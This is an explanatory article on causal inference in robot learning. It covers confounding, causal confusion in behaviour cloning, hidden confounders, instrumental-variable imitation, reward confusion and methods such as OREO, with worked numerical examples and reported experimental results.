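# Causal reasoning in robot learning: explaining failures, generalising policies and learning dynamics

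## Causal models and learned robot policies

Causal robot learning applies causal inference, a set of methods for telling causes from correlations, to robots that learn their behaviour from data. Such a robot can perform well in the laboratory where the data was collected but badly in the building next door, because it learned a pattern that held only in the laboratory. Researchers use causal methods to identify which patterns will still hold in a new place, and to work out how the robot's own actions contributed to a task's success or failure.

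### How a robot learns what to do

A policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. It is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs motor commands. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies that also take a written instruction. In *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe most VLAs as direct mappings from observation to action, learned by imitation.

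Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation. A person operates the robot, the system records each observation with the action the person took, and supervised learning trains the network to predict the action from the observation. The recordings show what the operator did but not why. There can also be few of them. Li and colleagues adapt a large pretrained model to a new robot with as few as 50 demonstrations, and in a dataset that small, many things are correlated by chance.

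In reinforcement learning, the robot instead tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards. Hellström (2021) points out in *The relevance of causation in robotics* that this resembles an experiment, because the robot picks the actions itself.

Both methods run into distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and comes to associate a blue sky with safety. The usual guarantees of statistical learning assume that training and test cases come from the same distribution, so they do not apply when the car is driven somewhere with grey skies.

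### Gripping heavy and light objects

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An operator remotely controls an arm that lifts objects out of a bin. Half the objects are heavy. The operator grips firmly for 80% of the heavy objects and 20% of the light ones. A thousand attempts then look like this:

| Object | Grip | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
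| Light | Gentle | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
| Light | Firm | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Heavy | Gentle | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Heavy | Firm | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |

The firm grip does better than the gentle grip on both light and heavy objects. However, the gentle grip appears better when the log is analysed without regard to weight, with 400 successes in 500 attempts (a rate of 0.80) compared with 335 in 500 (0.67) for the firm grip.

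A causal graph shows where the comparison goes wrong. In such a graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Call the weight Z, the grip X and the success of the lift Y. Arrows run from Z to X, because the operator adapts the grip to the weight, and from both Z and X to Y. Weight is therefore a confounder, a common cause of grip and success, and most firm grips in the log were attempts at objects that were hard to lift. A confounder can make two variables correlate when neither affects the other. When one does affect the other, the confounder distorts the apparent size or even the direction of the effect.

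A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable:

Z := f(U₁)

X := g(Z, U₂)

Y := h(X, Z, U₃)

The U terms are noise and stand for everything the graph leaves out, such as the exact point of contact or a lapse in the operator's attention. The model relies on these terms being independent of one another, as Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) state in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. If wet objects made the operator squeeze harder and also slipped more, U₂ and U₃ would share a cause, and wetness would need its own variable in the graph.

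From the graph and the independent noise it follows that the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable: P(Z, X, Y) = P(Z) P(X | Z) P(Y | X, Z). An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the grip from outside. It replaces the operator's equation with a constant, which deletes the factor P(X | Z) and leaves the other two alone. Summing over the weights gives the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

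The raw comparison weights the same success rates by P(Z = z | X = x), the mix of objects that received each grip, whereas the formula weights them by P(Z = z), the mix in the bin. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775 for a firm grip and 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65 for a gentle one, so it favours the firm grip, while the raw comparison favours the gentle one.

If the arm moves to a warehouse where 90% of the objects are heavy, only one causal factor, P(Z), changes. The four success rates in the table still hold, and the formula gives 0.635 for the firm grip and 0.45 for the gentle one. In the raw log from the new site, the firm grip would now have the higher success rate too, 0.61 to 0.55, although neither the operator's habits nor the physics changed. Schölkopf and colleagues propose more generally that small shifts in a distribution usually alter only a few of the causal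 factors, while a factorisation that ignores causal direction tends to change throughout.

Adjustment works only under certain conditions. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a causal quantity as identifiable when any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observed data must also agree on that quantity. In the bin example, identifying the grip's effect requires that the log record weight, that no unrecorded factor affect both the choice of grip and the outcome, and that each grip be tried at each weight. If the log also recorded whether the object slipped just after contact, the adjustment should leave that out, because slipping is one way the grip affects the outcome. Comparing only attempts with equal slipping would remove part of the grip's effect.

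The formula sums over weight, so it can't be used when the log doesn't record weight. Reinforcement learning from logged data has the same problem. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues show that a hidden variable that influenced both the logged action and the reward biases the estimated value of the action. A robot can often run an experiment that an epidemiologist can't, by choosing the grip at random for a few hundred attempts. Weight then has no influence on the choice of grip, so the raw comparison between grips measures the causal effect.

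### The same reversal in a simulated corridor

Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*, created a case very similar to the bin example. Their simulated robot crosses a T-shaped corridor junction among five pedestrians and can flash a light to ask people to make way. In some runs, suitcases block part of the junction. The robot measures one gap and cannot tell a suitcase from a person, so it signals more often when suitcases are present, even though they cannot respond to the signal.

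In 100 runs, the robot reached its goal in 63% of those with a signal and 84% of those without, so the signal appeared to lower the success rate by 21 percentage points. When the floor was clear, the robot succeeded in 19 of 19 runs with the signal and 51 of 52 without it. When there were suitcases, it succeeded in 5 of 19 runs with the signal and 1 of 10 without it. Adjusted for suitcases, the effect of the signal is a gain of 6 percentage points.

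The explanation of the misleading raw figure is convincing, but the gain depends on very few runs. Two more successes among the ten obstructed runs without a signal would have reduced it to about zero. The simulated pedestrians also obeyed the light every time, and the researchers took their graph from the mechanisms they had built into the simulator, which nobody can do for a real hospital corridor. They tried a second graph, with an arrow from earlier to later crowding, and got a gain of 11 points. The robot never signalled in an open passage, so the data contain no evidence about that case, whichever graph is used.

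### What would have happened otherwise

Interventions concern what an action does across many attempts, while a counterfactual is about what would have happened in one particular attempt if one thing had been different and the situation otherwise the same. For example, after a robot drops a heavy object that it gripped gently, a counterfactual question is whether a firm grip would have held it.

Firm grips hold heavy objects at a rate of 0.60, but this isn't necessarily the probability that a firm grip would have prevented the drop, because the failure is itself evidence about the attempt. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that a counterfactual requires holding the noise at the value it had. This requires a structural causal model, whereas a graph with probabilities is enough for an intervention. In one such model, the difficulty of lifting a heavy object depends on a single noise value, drawn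 uniformly between 0 and 1. A gentle grip holds if the value is below 0.40, and a firm one if it is below 0.60. The drop puts the value above 0.40, so a firm grip would have saved one in three such attempts. In another model, whether a firm grip would hold is independent of whether a gentle one would, and the answer is 0.60. Both models reproduce every rate in the table and would match the results of any randomised trial of the two grips, so choosing between them requires knowledge of how objects slip.

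### Three questions about causes

Papers on causal robot learning often conflate three questions: what causes the expert's action, what causes the task's outcome, and what the trained policy responds to. These questions have different answers in the bin example.

Behaviour cloning has to learn how the operator's grip depends on weight, but learning this correctly guarantees only a faithful copy of the operator. A policy that senses weight and reproduces the operator's habits succeeds in 73.5% of attempts, compared with 77.5% if it always gripped firmly. If the robot cannot sense weight, a cloned policy that matches the operator's overall frequencies grips firmly half the time regardless of the object, and its success rate drops to about 71%.

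The outcome depends on weight and grip, and perhaps on surface friction that the operator never noticed. Friction would then matter for reinforcement learning and for diagnosing why an object was dropped, but it would not help predict the operator's next action.

A trained network may respond to features that did not guide the operator. If the heavy objects in the training bin happened to be dark, the network may set its grip by colour. Painting a lightweight object black would then change the policy's grip, but not the operator's grip or the chance that a given grip would lift the object. In this example, colour is a cause of the policy's action only. Researchers call such reliance on a correlate of the expert's action causal confusion, and Hellström's review describes a car that learns to brake when its own brake lamp lights up. If colour and weight always coincided in the demonstrations,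 no analysis of the logs could reveal which of the two the network uses, so someone would have to change the colour and observe the grip.

### How the field formed

Robotics researchers were late to adopt the vocabulary of causal models. Hellström's review sorted robot causal reasoning into eight categories, from learning how motor forces move the robot's own limbs to planning and counterfactual invention. Hellström found papers in all eight, but very few in any category except "mind reading" (inferring people's intentions from their actions), which had somewhat more. Hellström argues that learning from demonstration is causal by definition, because the demonstrator acts to bring something about. Most published methods nevertheless relied on observed correlations.

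Hellström offered two reasons for the neglect. First, causal theory had developed around population averages in fields like econometrics, whereas a robot must reason about particular objects and people. Second, the relevant causes are high-level, such as objects and intentions, but sensors output distances and pixels. In the same year, Schölkopf and colleagues turned the second problem into a research programme called causal representation learning, which aims to discover causal variables from raw observations. Most earlier work on causality had taken the variables as given.

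Progress on actual robots was slow at first. In early 2023, the review *Deep causal learning for robotic intelligence* (2023) still described methods that combine deep networks with causal learning as untested on intelligent robots. The position paper *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (2024) argued that large general-purpose models would need causal structure to predict physical interactions accurately. Recent surveys have more work to cover. Ge and colleagues divide causal decision making into learning the structure, learning the size of effects, and learning policies. da Costa Cunha and colleagues survey reinforcement learning and provide eleven new test environments built around problems such as hidden confounders. Baldo and colleagues observe that most of the work in robotics so far concerns manipulation, the handling of objects.

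### Two meanings of "causal"

da Costa Cunha and colleagues excluded work that mentions causality without modelling it. A reader of the literature on world models needs the same filter. A world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment will change, usually given the robot's action, and in several recent papers "causal" describes only the order in which such a model processes time.

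*Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* uses "causal" to refer to order in time. Its system, LingBot-VA, predicts the next stretch of video and then infers the motor commands that would produce it. Video and actions form one sequence, and a mask on the network's attention keeps later stretches from influencing earlier ones. Li and colleagues justify this on the physical ground that "the present state depends only on the past". The method involves no causal graph, confounder or do-operator. On the 50 two-armed tasks of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, the system succeeded in 92.9% of trials with fixed layouts and 91.6% with randomised ones, against 88.7% and 87.0% for the next-best system. Li and colleagues presented the work at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, with the model renamed CauVA.

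A model that uses only past events to predict later ones can still be confounded. In the bin example, the object's weight comes before the grip, and the grip comes before the lift. A sequence model of this kind, trained on logs that omit object weight, would correctly predict an 80% success rate for gentle grips and 67% for firm ones, but anyone who used those predictions to choose a grip would wrongly choose the gentle one.

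*RoboJEPA* (2026) also uses "causal" in the temporal sense, for attention that reaches back over a window of eight time steps. So does *CDP* (2025), a "causal diffusion" policy that generates new actions from past ones. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) defines causal influence as time-lagged prediction, so a variable counts as an influence if its past values help to predict the future state. This definition requires more than a causal mask does, but the colour of the objects in the bin could still meet it whenever colour carries information about an unrecorded weight.

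*CAG-WAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also a world model for manipulation, uses the inferential meaning. In its graph, the current observation influences both the action a policy proposes and how the scene would develop without that action. An action that moves the gripper away from an object can therefore score well because the scene was going to turn out well anyway. The system predicts two futures from the same observation, one with the proposed action and one without it, and takes the difference between their scores as the action's gain. Training rewards that gain, and in use the system revises an action whose gain is too low. The current observation is the graph's only common cause of action and outcome, so the adjustment covers only what the robot's sensors register. It would miss an unseen weight that had affected both the actions and the results in the training data.

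## How imitated policies come to rely on the wrong cues

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive by behaviour cloning from the same recordings. Network A's input images show the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well in training, but only B drives well on the road, even though A has more information.

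The driver's own actions create the misleading cue. The driver sees a pedestrian and brakes, and braking turns on the light. In the next frame the pedestrian is still there, the light is on, and the driver is still braking. So the light predicts braking in almost every frame, and it is probably easier to learn than all the things that can make a driver stop. Suppose the camera records ten frames a second and the driver switches between braking and not braking once every ten seconds. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on then matches the driver in 99 frames out of 100. Recordings held out from training contain the same pattern, so its error on them is also 1%.

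When the network drives the car, the brake light depends on the network's own actions. The light is off when the car sets out, so the network doesn't brake and the light stays off, even if someone steps into the road. The 1% of frames that the network got wrong were the ones in which the human driver changed what the car was doing.

De Haan and colleagues say a robust policy should match P(A | do(X)), the distribution of the expert's action A when an intervention sets the observation X from outside. If a mechanic switched the dashboard light on by hand, the driver would not brake. They call the light a nuisance variable because it correlates with the expert's action without influencing it.

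### Adding the previous action to the input

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained policies with and without a cue like the brake light. They used MountainCar (a weak car that has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one condition, the policy's input included the previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no symbol. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

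All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies that didn't see the previous action earned rewards approaching the expert's, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had lower held-out error than the one that didn't, but scored worse when it played.

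The recordings alone could not distinguish the nuisance variable from the real causes of the expert's action. In MountainCar, the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. A standard causal discovery method would next hold the previous state and action fixed and measure the remaining information. All three values then fell below 0.03 bits, with the nuisance variable highest. Because the game's physics is deterministic, the previous state and action already determine the current position and velocity, so the real causes provide no further information. De Haan and colleagues' repair algorithm therefore intervenes, by running candidate policies or querying the expert.

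For a more realistic case, they reproduced results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained two policies to imitate the navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames, and tested their driving in eight places that were not in the training data. Only one of the two policies received the car's past positions as input.

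| Input | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how badly the policy predicts the expert's recorded actions, so lower is better. Adding history improved prediction, but the car drove about half as far between interventions and collided almost twice as often. The collision counts vary a lot, and the comparison doesn't identify which part of the history the network relied on. Recovery examples don't guarantee protection against this failure, since Wang and colleagues had perturbed the expert's driving every 30 seconds to include some in the data.

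### Is anything confounded?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that such policies fail but reject de Haan and colleagues' explanation that the previous state and action act as a confounder. Spencer and colleagues argue that the learner observes every variable in these tests, so P(A | X) and P(A | do(X)) are the same. Behaviour cloning would then recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every combination of inputs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) take the same view in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*.

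The two camps are partly talking about different pairs of variables. The light and the driver's next action do have a common cause, the earlier appearance of the pedestrian. But the pedestrian is also in the image, and among frames that show the same pedestrian in the same place, the light carries no further information about what the driver will do. As with a bin log that does record weight, the information needed for the adjustment is there, but the network fails to use it. Spencer and colleagues are therefore right on the strict definition of confounding.

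They blame covariate shift instead, the kind of distribution shift in which the inputs change but the correct response to each input stays the same. Here feedback causes the shift, because each action affects the next input. If a car brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, and it brakes again. Limited data, or a network that can't represent the expert's policy, leaves some prediction error, and that error is concentrated on the features in the feedback loop.

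The damage this does depends on the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and the robot has a probability ε of choosing a wrong action on states like those in the demonstrations. The first mistake can come at any step. In the worst case, it takes the robot to a state the expert never visited, and every remaining step goes wrong too. The expected extra loss can therefore grow as T²ε. If the robot can recover from each mistake with a bounded loss, it grows only as Tε. For a task of 1,000 steps with ε = 0.0001, T²ε is 100 and Tε is 0.1.

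Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- Easy: the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. Enough data brings ε to zero, and plain behaviour cloning works.
- Hard: the network can't represent the policy, and there are states the expert never visits. Growth with T² is then unavoidable unless the expert labels the states that the robot reaches, as in the algorithm DAgger, which brings the growth down to T.
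- "Goldilocks": the network can't represent the policy, but the robot visits no state more than C times as often as the expert did. Behaviour cloning's extra cost grows as TCε at most, and C can be large. Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator can remove the factor C, by giving more weight to recorded states that the robot visits often.

They suspect that many real robot problems fall in the Goldilocks regime and the usual benchmarks in the easy one. To check, they cloned experts from 25 demonstrations per task, with and without the previous action in the input. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

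| Task | Expert | Cloned | Cloned, with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

On MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found a clear loss, seeing the previous action did not harm the policy. Spencer and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger optimisation and different networks. This is good evidence that the earlier failure was not inherent to the task, but weaker evidence against the phenomenon in general. The table does not include Atari games or Hopper (plain cloning did well on Hopper, scoring 3,258 against the expert's 3,554), and rewards on Walker2d and Ant fell when the policy saw its previous action, though both varied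 widely between runs.

More recent work on robot memory favours the explanation from limited data. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password, which requires remembering how many buttons it has pressed. Policies that saw past images could track their progress on the expert's runs but were much less accurate on their own. The error in reading the count from the network's features was 7.2 times as high on the policy's own runs when it predicted 10 actions at a time, and 2.9 times as high when it predicted 50. This difference makes sense if the shortcut is to repeat the last action, which predicts the next step much better than the fiftieth.

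Sobol Mark and colleagues then trained the network explicitly to output the number of buttons pressed, which the policy needs for the task. The count became more accurate on new expert runs, but on the robot's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to infer the count from cues that were reliable only when the expert was in control. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is coverage of possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with length.

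De Haan and colleagues' observation still holds: a policy can predict the expert's actions better and still behave worse, and held-out error won't reveal this. The dispute matters mostly for choosing a remedy. If the learner sees everything relevant, more varied demonstrations should eventually fix the problem.

### When the expert sees more than the robot

That fix fails when the robot can't observe something that influences both the expert's action and the outcome. Spencer and colleagues concede that de Haan and colleagues would be right about such a case, and that performance would stay poor even with infinite data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the brake light example as such a case, with the road hazard as hidden noise that causes both the braking and the light. That description fits only if the hazard, such as a pedestrian, is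 hidden from the camera.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example in which copying the expert perfectly is useless. A drone films a motorway from above and records the positions and speeds of the cars (Z) and one driver's acceleration (X). The driver also reacts to the tail light of the car in front (L), which the drone can't see. In a toy version every variable is 0 or 1, U is a fair coin flip independent of Z, and ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ:

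L := Z ⊕ U

X := Z ⊕ (1 − L)

Y := X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

Substituting the first equation into the others gives X = 1 − U for the driver, and a reward Y of 1 whenever X differs from U. The driver can work out U from Z and L, and so always gets a reward of 1. In the drone's data, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of Z. A clone that reproduces those frequencies exactly averages a reward of 0.5, as does any other policy that uses only Z, because Z carries no information about U.

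Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the observed data determine a policy that achieves the expert's distribution of rewards in every model compatible with the causal graph. Behaviour cloning meets this condition when the robot sees all the direct causes of the expert's action and no hidden factor influences both that action and another variable in the graph. Spencer and colleagues had this situation in mind.

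For other cases, the π-backdoor criterion provides a graphical test. It uses the graph, including the hidden variables, with the arrows that leave the action deleted. The criterion is met if some set of variables that the robot observes before acting blocks every remaining path between action and reward. Conditioning on a common cause blocks the path through it. A path on which two arrows meet at one variable is already blocked, and conditioning on that variable opens it. If a suitable set exists, cloning the expert's action from exactly those variables reproduces the expert's performance. If none exists, the graph alone can't guarantee imitation.

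Imitation fails in the motorway example because the path from acceleration back to the tail light and on to the reward stays open. It fails for a similar reason in the previous section's bin example when the robot can't sense weight.

The test can also show that a robot should ignore something it sees. In a second motorway problem, the tail light no longer affects the reward directly, but the drone also records whether a car on the left brakes. That car reacts to the same tail light and to the weather, which also affects the reward. Conditioning on the left car's braking therefore links the tail light to the weather, since a car that brakes in fine weather was probably reacting to the light. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the imitator's and the expert's reward distributions, which was 0.0018 when the policy used only the speed of the car in front and 0.2937 when it also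 used the left car's braking. As with the dashboard, the extra information made performance worse, but here more data would not help.

The test uses only the shape of the graph, so a problem that fails it may still have a policy that matches the expert. Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that sometimes finds such a policy by using the probabilities in the data.

Robots take many actions in a row, and *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the test to sequences by applying it to each action, starting from the last. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tried a version of this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. The wind also pushes the robot. The test excludes the compass for the same reason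 it excluded the left car. Methods that used every input had success rates close to zero once the wind changed.

Behaviour cloning without the compass reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps. That figure fell to 71.2% in a large maze with runs of about 700 steps, and to 30.8% when a humanoid had to walk for more than 1,000 steps. Tagor and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors that compound. So the problem Spencer and colleagues described still occurs without the confounded input, and a robot may well have both problems at once. Tagor and colleagues' own methods, which also learn from the robot's trial runs, averaged 90% of the expert's success rate.

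In all these experiments, the researchers knew the causal graph because they had built the environment. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues warn in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) that causal assumptions often can't be tested with the available data. For example, someone who leaves the wind out of the graph will keep the compass as an input to the policy, even though it is a misleading cue.

### Filtering out the wind

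With a stronger assumption about how the hidden factor acts, imitation can succeed where the graphical test fails. Swamy and colleagues consider a pilot who flies a quadcopter in persistent wind. The recorded action is the pilot's intended action plus noise, and each gust lasts long enough to affect two consecutive actions:

aₜ = π(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

Here π is the pilot's policy, s the state and u the gusts. The gust uₜ₋₁ also disturbed the previous action, which helped bring the quadcopter to its current state. The gust therefore affects both the input and the output of the regression that behaviour cloning performs.

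In an invented example, the state is a craft's sideways distance from a straight line and the action is its sideways movement in one step. The pilot always corrects half of the current distance, and the gusts are independent and equally strong on average. A gust that pushes the craft to the right does so again on the next step, so when the craft is on the right, the recorded movement back is smaller than the pilot intended. Regressing movement on distance gives a correction of a quarter of the distance instead of half, and a longer recording would not fix this. In the same wind, a clone with that weaker correction would have twice the pilot's variance in distance from the line.

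Swamy and colleagues solve this with instrumental variables, a technique from econometrics. An instrument must help predict the input, be independent of the hidden noise, and affect the output only through the input. The previous state sₜ₋₁ qualifies because the craft was in that state before the gust uₜ₋₁ struck. In the linear case, the estimate is the instrument's covariance with the action divided by its covariance with the current state. In the invented example, these covariances are −1.5 and 3 times the variance of one gust, so the estimate is −0.5, which is the pilot's true correction.

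Two algorithms handle nonlinear policies. DoubIL first clones the pilot with ordinary behaviour cloning, then uses the clone and a simulator to generate a fresh current state from each previous one. The fresh states contain new gusts, so they don't share noise with the recorded actions, and DoubIL trains a second clone to map these states to those actions. ResiduIL needs no simulator and instead trains the policy against an adversary that tries to predict the policy's errors from the previous state. On simulated HalfCheetah and Ant robots with added noise, both algorithms beat behaviour cloning and nearly matched the expert when they had enough data.

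This works only if the noise is additive in the action. If a gust lasts longer, the instrument has to come from further back in time, where it predicts the current state less well and the performance guarantee loosens. The bound in that guarantee also still grows with T². Comparing the instrumental method with ordinary cloning provides a check for hidden noise. If the two disagree strongly on a large dataset, the recordings are probably confounded in the states where they disagree.

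### The same failure in learned rewards

A robot can also learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of recorded attempts, then train by reinforcement learning to maximise it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for causal confusion in reward learning. Tien, He and colleagues studied it in three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They computed the preferences from a known true reward, so they could compare the learned reward with it.

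Rewards learned from 52,326 comparisons gave the better of two unseen attempts the higher score 93% to 98% of the time, but robots trained to maximise them did badly. An arm that had to reach a target succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% when it trained on the true reward, and a robot that had to scratch an itch succeeded in 1%, compared with 97%. The learned rewards scored this bad behaviour above that of the robots trained on the true reward, so faulty training of the robots did not cause the failures.

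In a feeding task, success was 60% instead of 99%. Nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon to the patient's mouth from the front, so the learned reward favoured a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the spoon's position is relevant and the data lacked attempts from behind.

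A separate failure occurred when the reward model lacked relevant information. In a feeding task, a policy trained on a learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had suitable inputs, but only 4% of the time when those inputs left out the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward also lacked information about the food but succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot was able to do the task without that information but could not learn from the comparisons what the task was.

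## Removing wrong cues when demonstrations are few

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) describes a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup. In every demonstration, a bowl sits just to the left of the cup. The arm could learn to reach for the cup or for the spot to the right of the bowl, and either rule would reproduce all the recorded movements.

Suppose a robot uses linear regression to learn a policy with weights W. Let each row of a matrix M hold the inputs at one time step, and let U hold the expert's actions, so the expert's own weights W\* satisfy MW\* = U. If some inputs always move together in the demonstrations, there is a nonzero V for which MV = 0. Then M(W\* + V) = U, so W\* + V fits the demonstrations as well as W\* does. If the robot learns W\* + V, its action will be wrong in a new scene where those inputs no longer move together, because V adds a nonzero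 term.

For a one-dimensional version with invented numbers, let c and b be the distances of the cup and the bowl from their average positions, and suppose the correct movement is c. In the demonstrations b = c, so any policy w₁c + w₂b whose weights add up to 1 fits them perfectly. The pseudo-inverse, a standard way to pick one solution, gives the smallest weights, one half each. If someone moves the cup by 10 cm and leaves the bowl alone, the gripper moves 5 cm and misses. More demonstrations in which b = c don't help.

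A small dataset contains such coincidences even if nobody arranged them. The bowl usually stays still during a demonstration, so ten demonstrations show only ten bowl positions, however many frames the camera records. A weighted combination of ten numbers describing the background can then generally match the cup's position exactly, and a camera image contains far more than ten numbers.

Dai and colleagues also claim that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but their derivation doesn't support this. It gives each weight an error variance proportional to 1/N for N samples, whatever the number of features, so keeping the total squared error constant only requires N to grow in proportion to the number of features.

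### Hiding objects at random

With no further information, a designer can at least discourage a policy from relying on a single object. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) do this with OREO, the method introduced in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They first train a network that compresses each image into a grid and labels every cell with one of 512 codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, OREO switches off each code with probability one half, hiding all the cells with that code at once. The policy therefore has to predict the expert's action from a changing selection of objects.

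Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. OREO's average score was 105.6%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. Behaviour cloning averaged 73.2%, and a method that hides random blocks of the image features averaged 91.7%. The median rose less, from 44.1% with behaviour cloning to 51.2% with OREO. In the driving simulator CARLA, with 150 demonstrations, success on routes with one turn rose from 43% to 70%.

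Park and colleagues acknowledge that OREO doesn't identify causes. It treats all objects alike, so in the linear example it would give the cup and the bowl equal weights. With only five demonstrations, it also did no better than cruder ways of hiding features, because the network that assigns the codes needs data too.

### Trying out policies on the robot

De Haan and colleagues get the missing information by running candidate policies. With n input variables, there are 2ⁿ subsets that might contain exactly the causes of the expert's action. They write a subset as a list G of n zeros and ones and train one network for all the subsets:

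π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, which sets the inputs outside the subset to zero. The network also receives G itself, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose value happens to be zero. Training draws a new random G for each example and minimises the error in predicting the expert's action. A search then looks for the best subset:

1. Give every input a weight of zero, so that all subsets are equally likely.
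2. Draw a subset G with probability proportional to exp(w · G), run π_G for one episode, and record the total reward.
3. Fit the weights w by linear regression, predicting the rewards of all the episodes so far from their subsets. Return to step 2.
4. When the budget of episodes runs out, keep the inputs with positive weights.

If the inputs include a dashboard brake light, episodes in which the policy receives this input tend to go badly, so the light's weight becomes negative. The linear score keeps the search manageable. De Haan and colleagues represent a Pong image with 30 variables, which gives more than a billion subsets but only 30 weights.

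The other mode uses an expert instead of a reward. The robot runs a mixture of the policies to collect states, and the algorithm picks the states where the policies disagree most. It measures disagreement by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (how much two probability distributions differ) between each π_G and the mixture. The expert says what to do in those states, and the algorithm fits the linear score to how well each subset's policy matches the expert's answers.

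On MountainCar and Hopper, the first mode took tens of episodes to select the true causes and perform nearly as well as policies trained without the nuisance variable. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. The expert mode needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards. The expert mode was ineffective on the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is a poor substitute for the reward.

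The search only makes sense if each input variable describes one thing. To test this, de Haan and colleagues rotated the three MountainCar inputs so that each mixed causes with nuisance. The reward after 30 episodes was −145, compared with −137 for the unmixed inputs. After 20 queries in the expert mode, it was −165, compared with −140. Camera pixels are always mixed in this way, so for Atari they first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the image. With that encoding, the search recovered the performance lost to the nuisance symbol in Pong and UpNDown. Park and colleagues later ran the method on their 27 games without trial episodes, and it scored 71.7%, slightly below plain cloning.

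A physical robot may break something while it tries out bad policies. The linear score can also misjudge an input whose usefulness depends on which other inputs the policy receives. And if the expert relied on something the robot doesn't observe, none of the candidate subsets is right.

### Varying the starting state

Whoever collects demonstrations can usually choose how each one starts, and *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses that choice as an experiment. In the middle of a demonstration, almost all variables are correlated because they share past causes. But if the experimenter draws the starting state at random, nothing else influences it, so anything that correlates with it is probably its effect.

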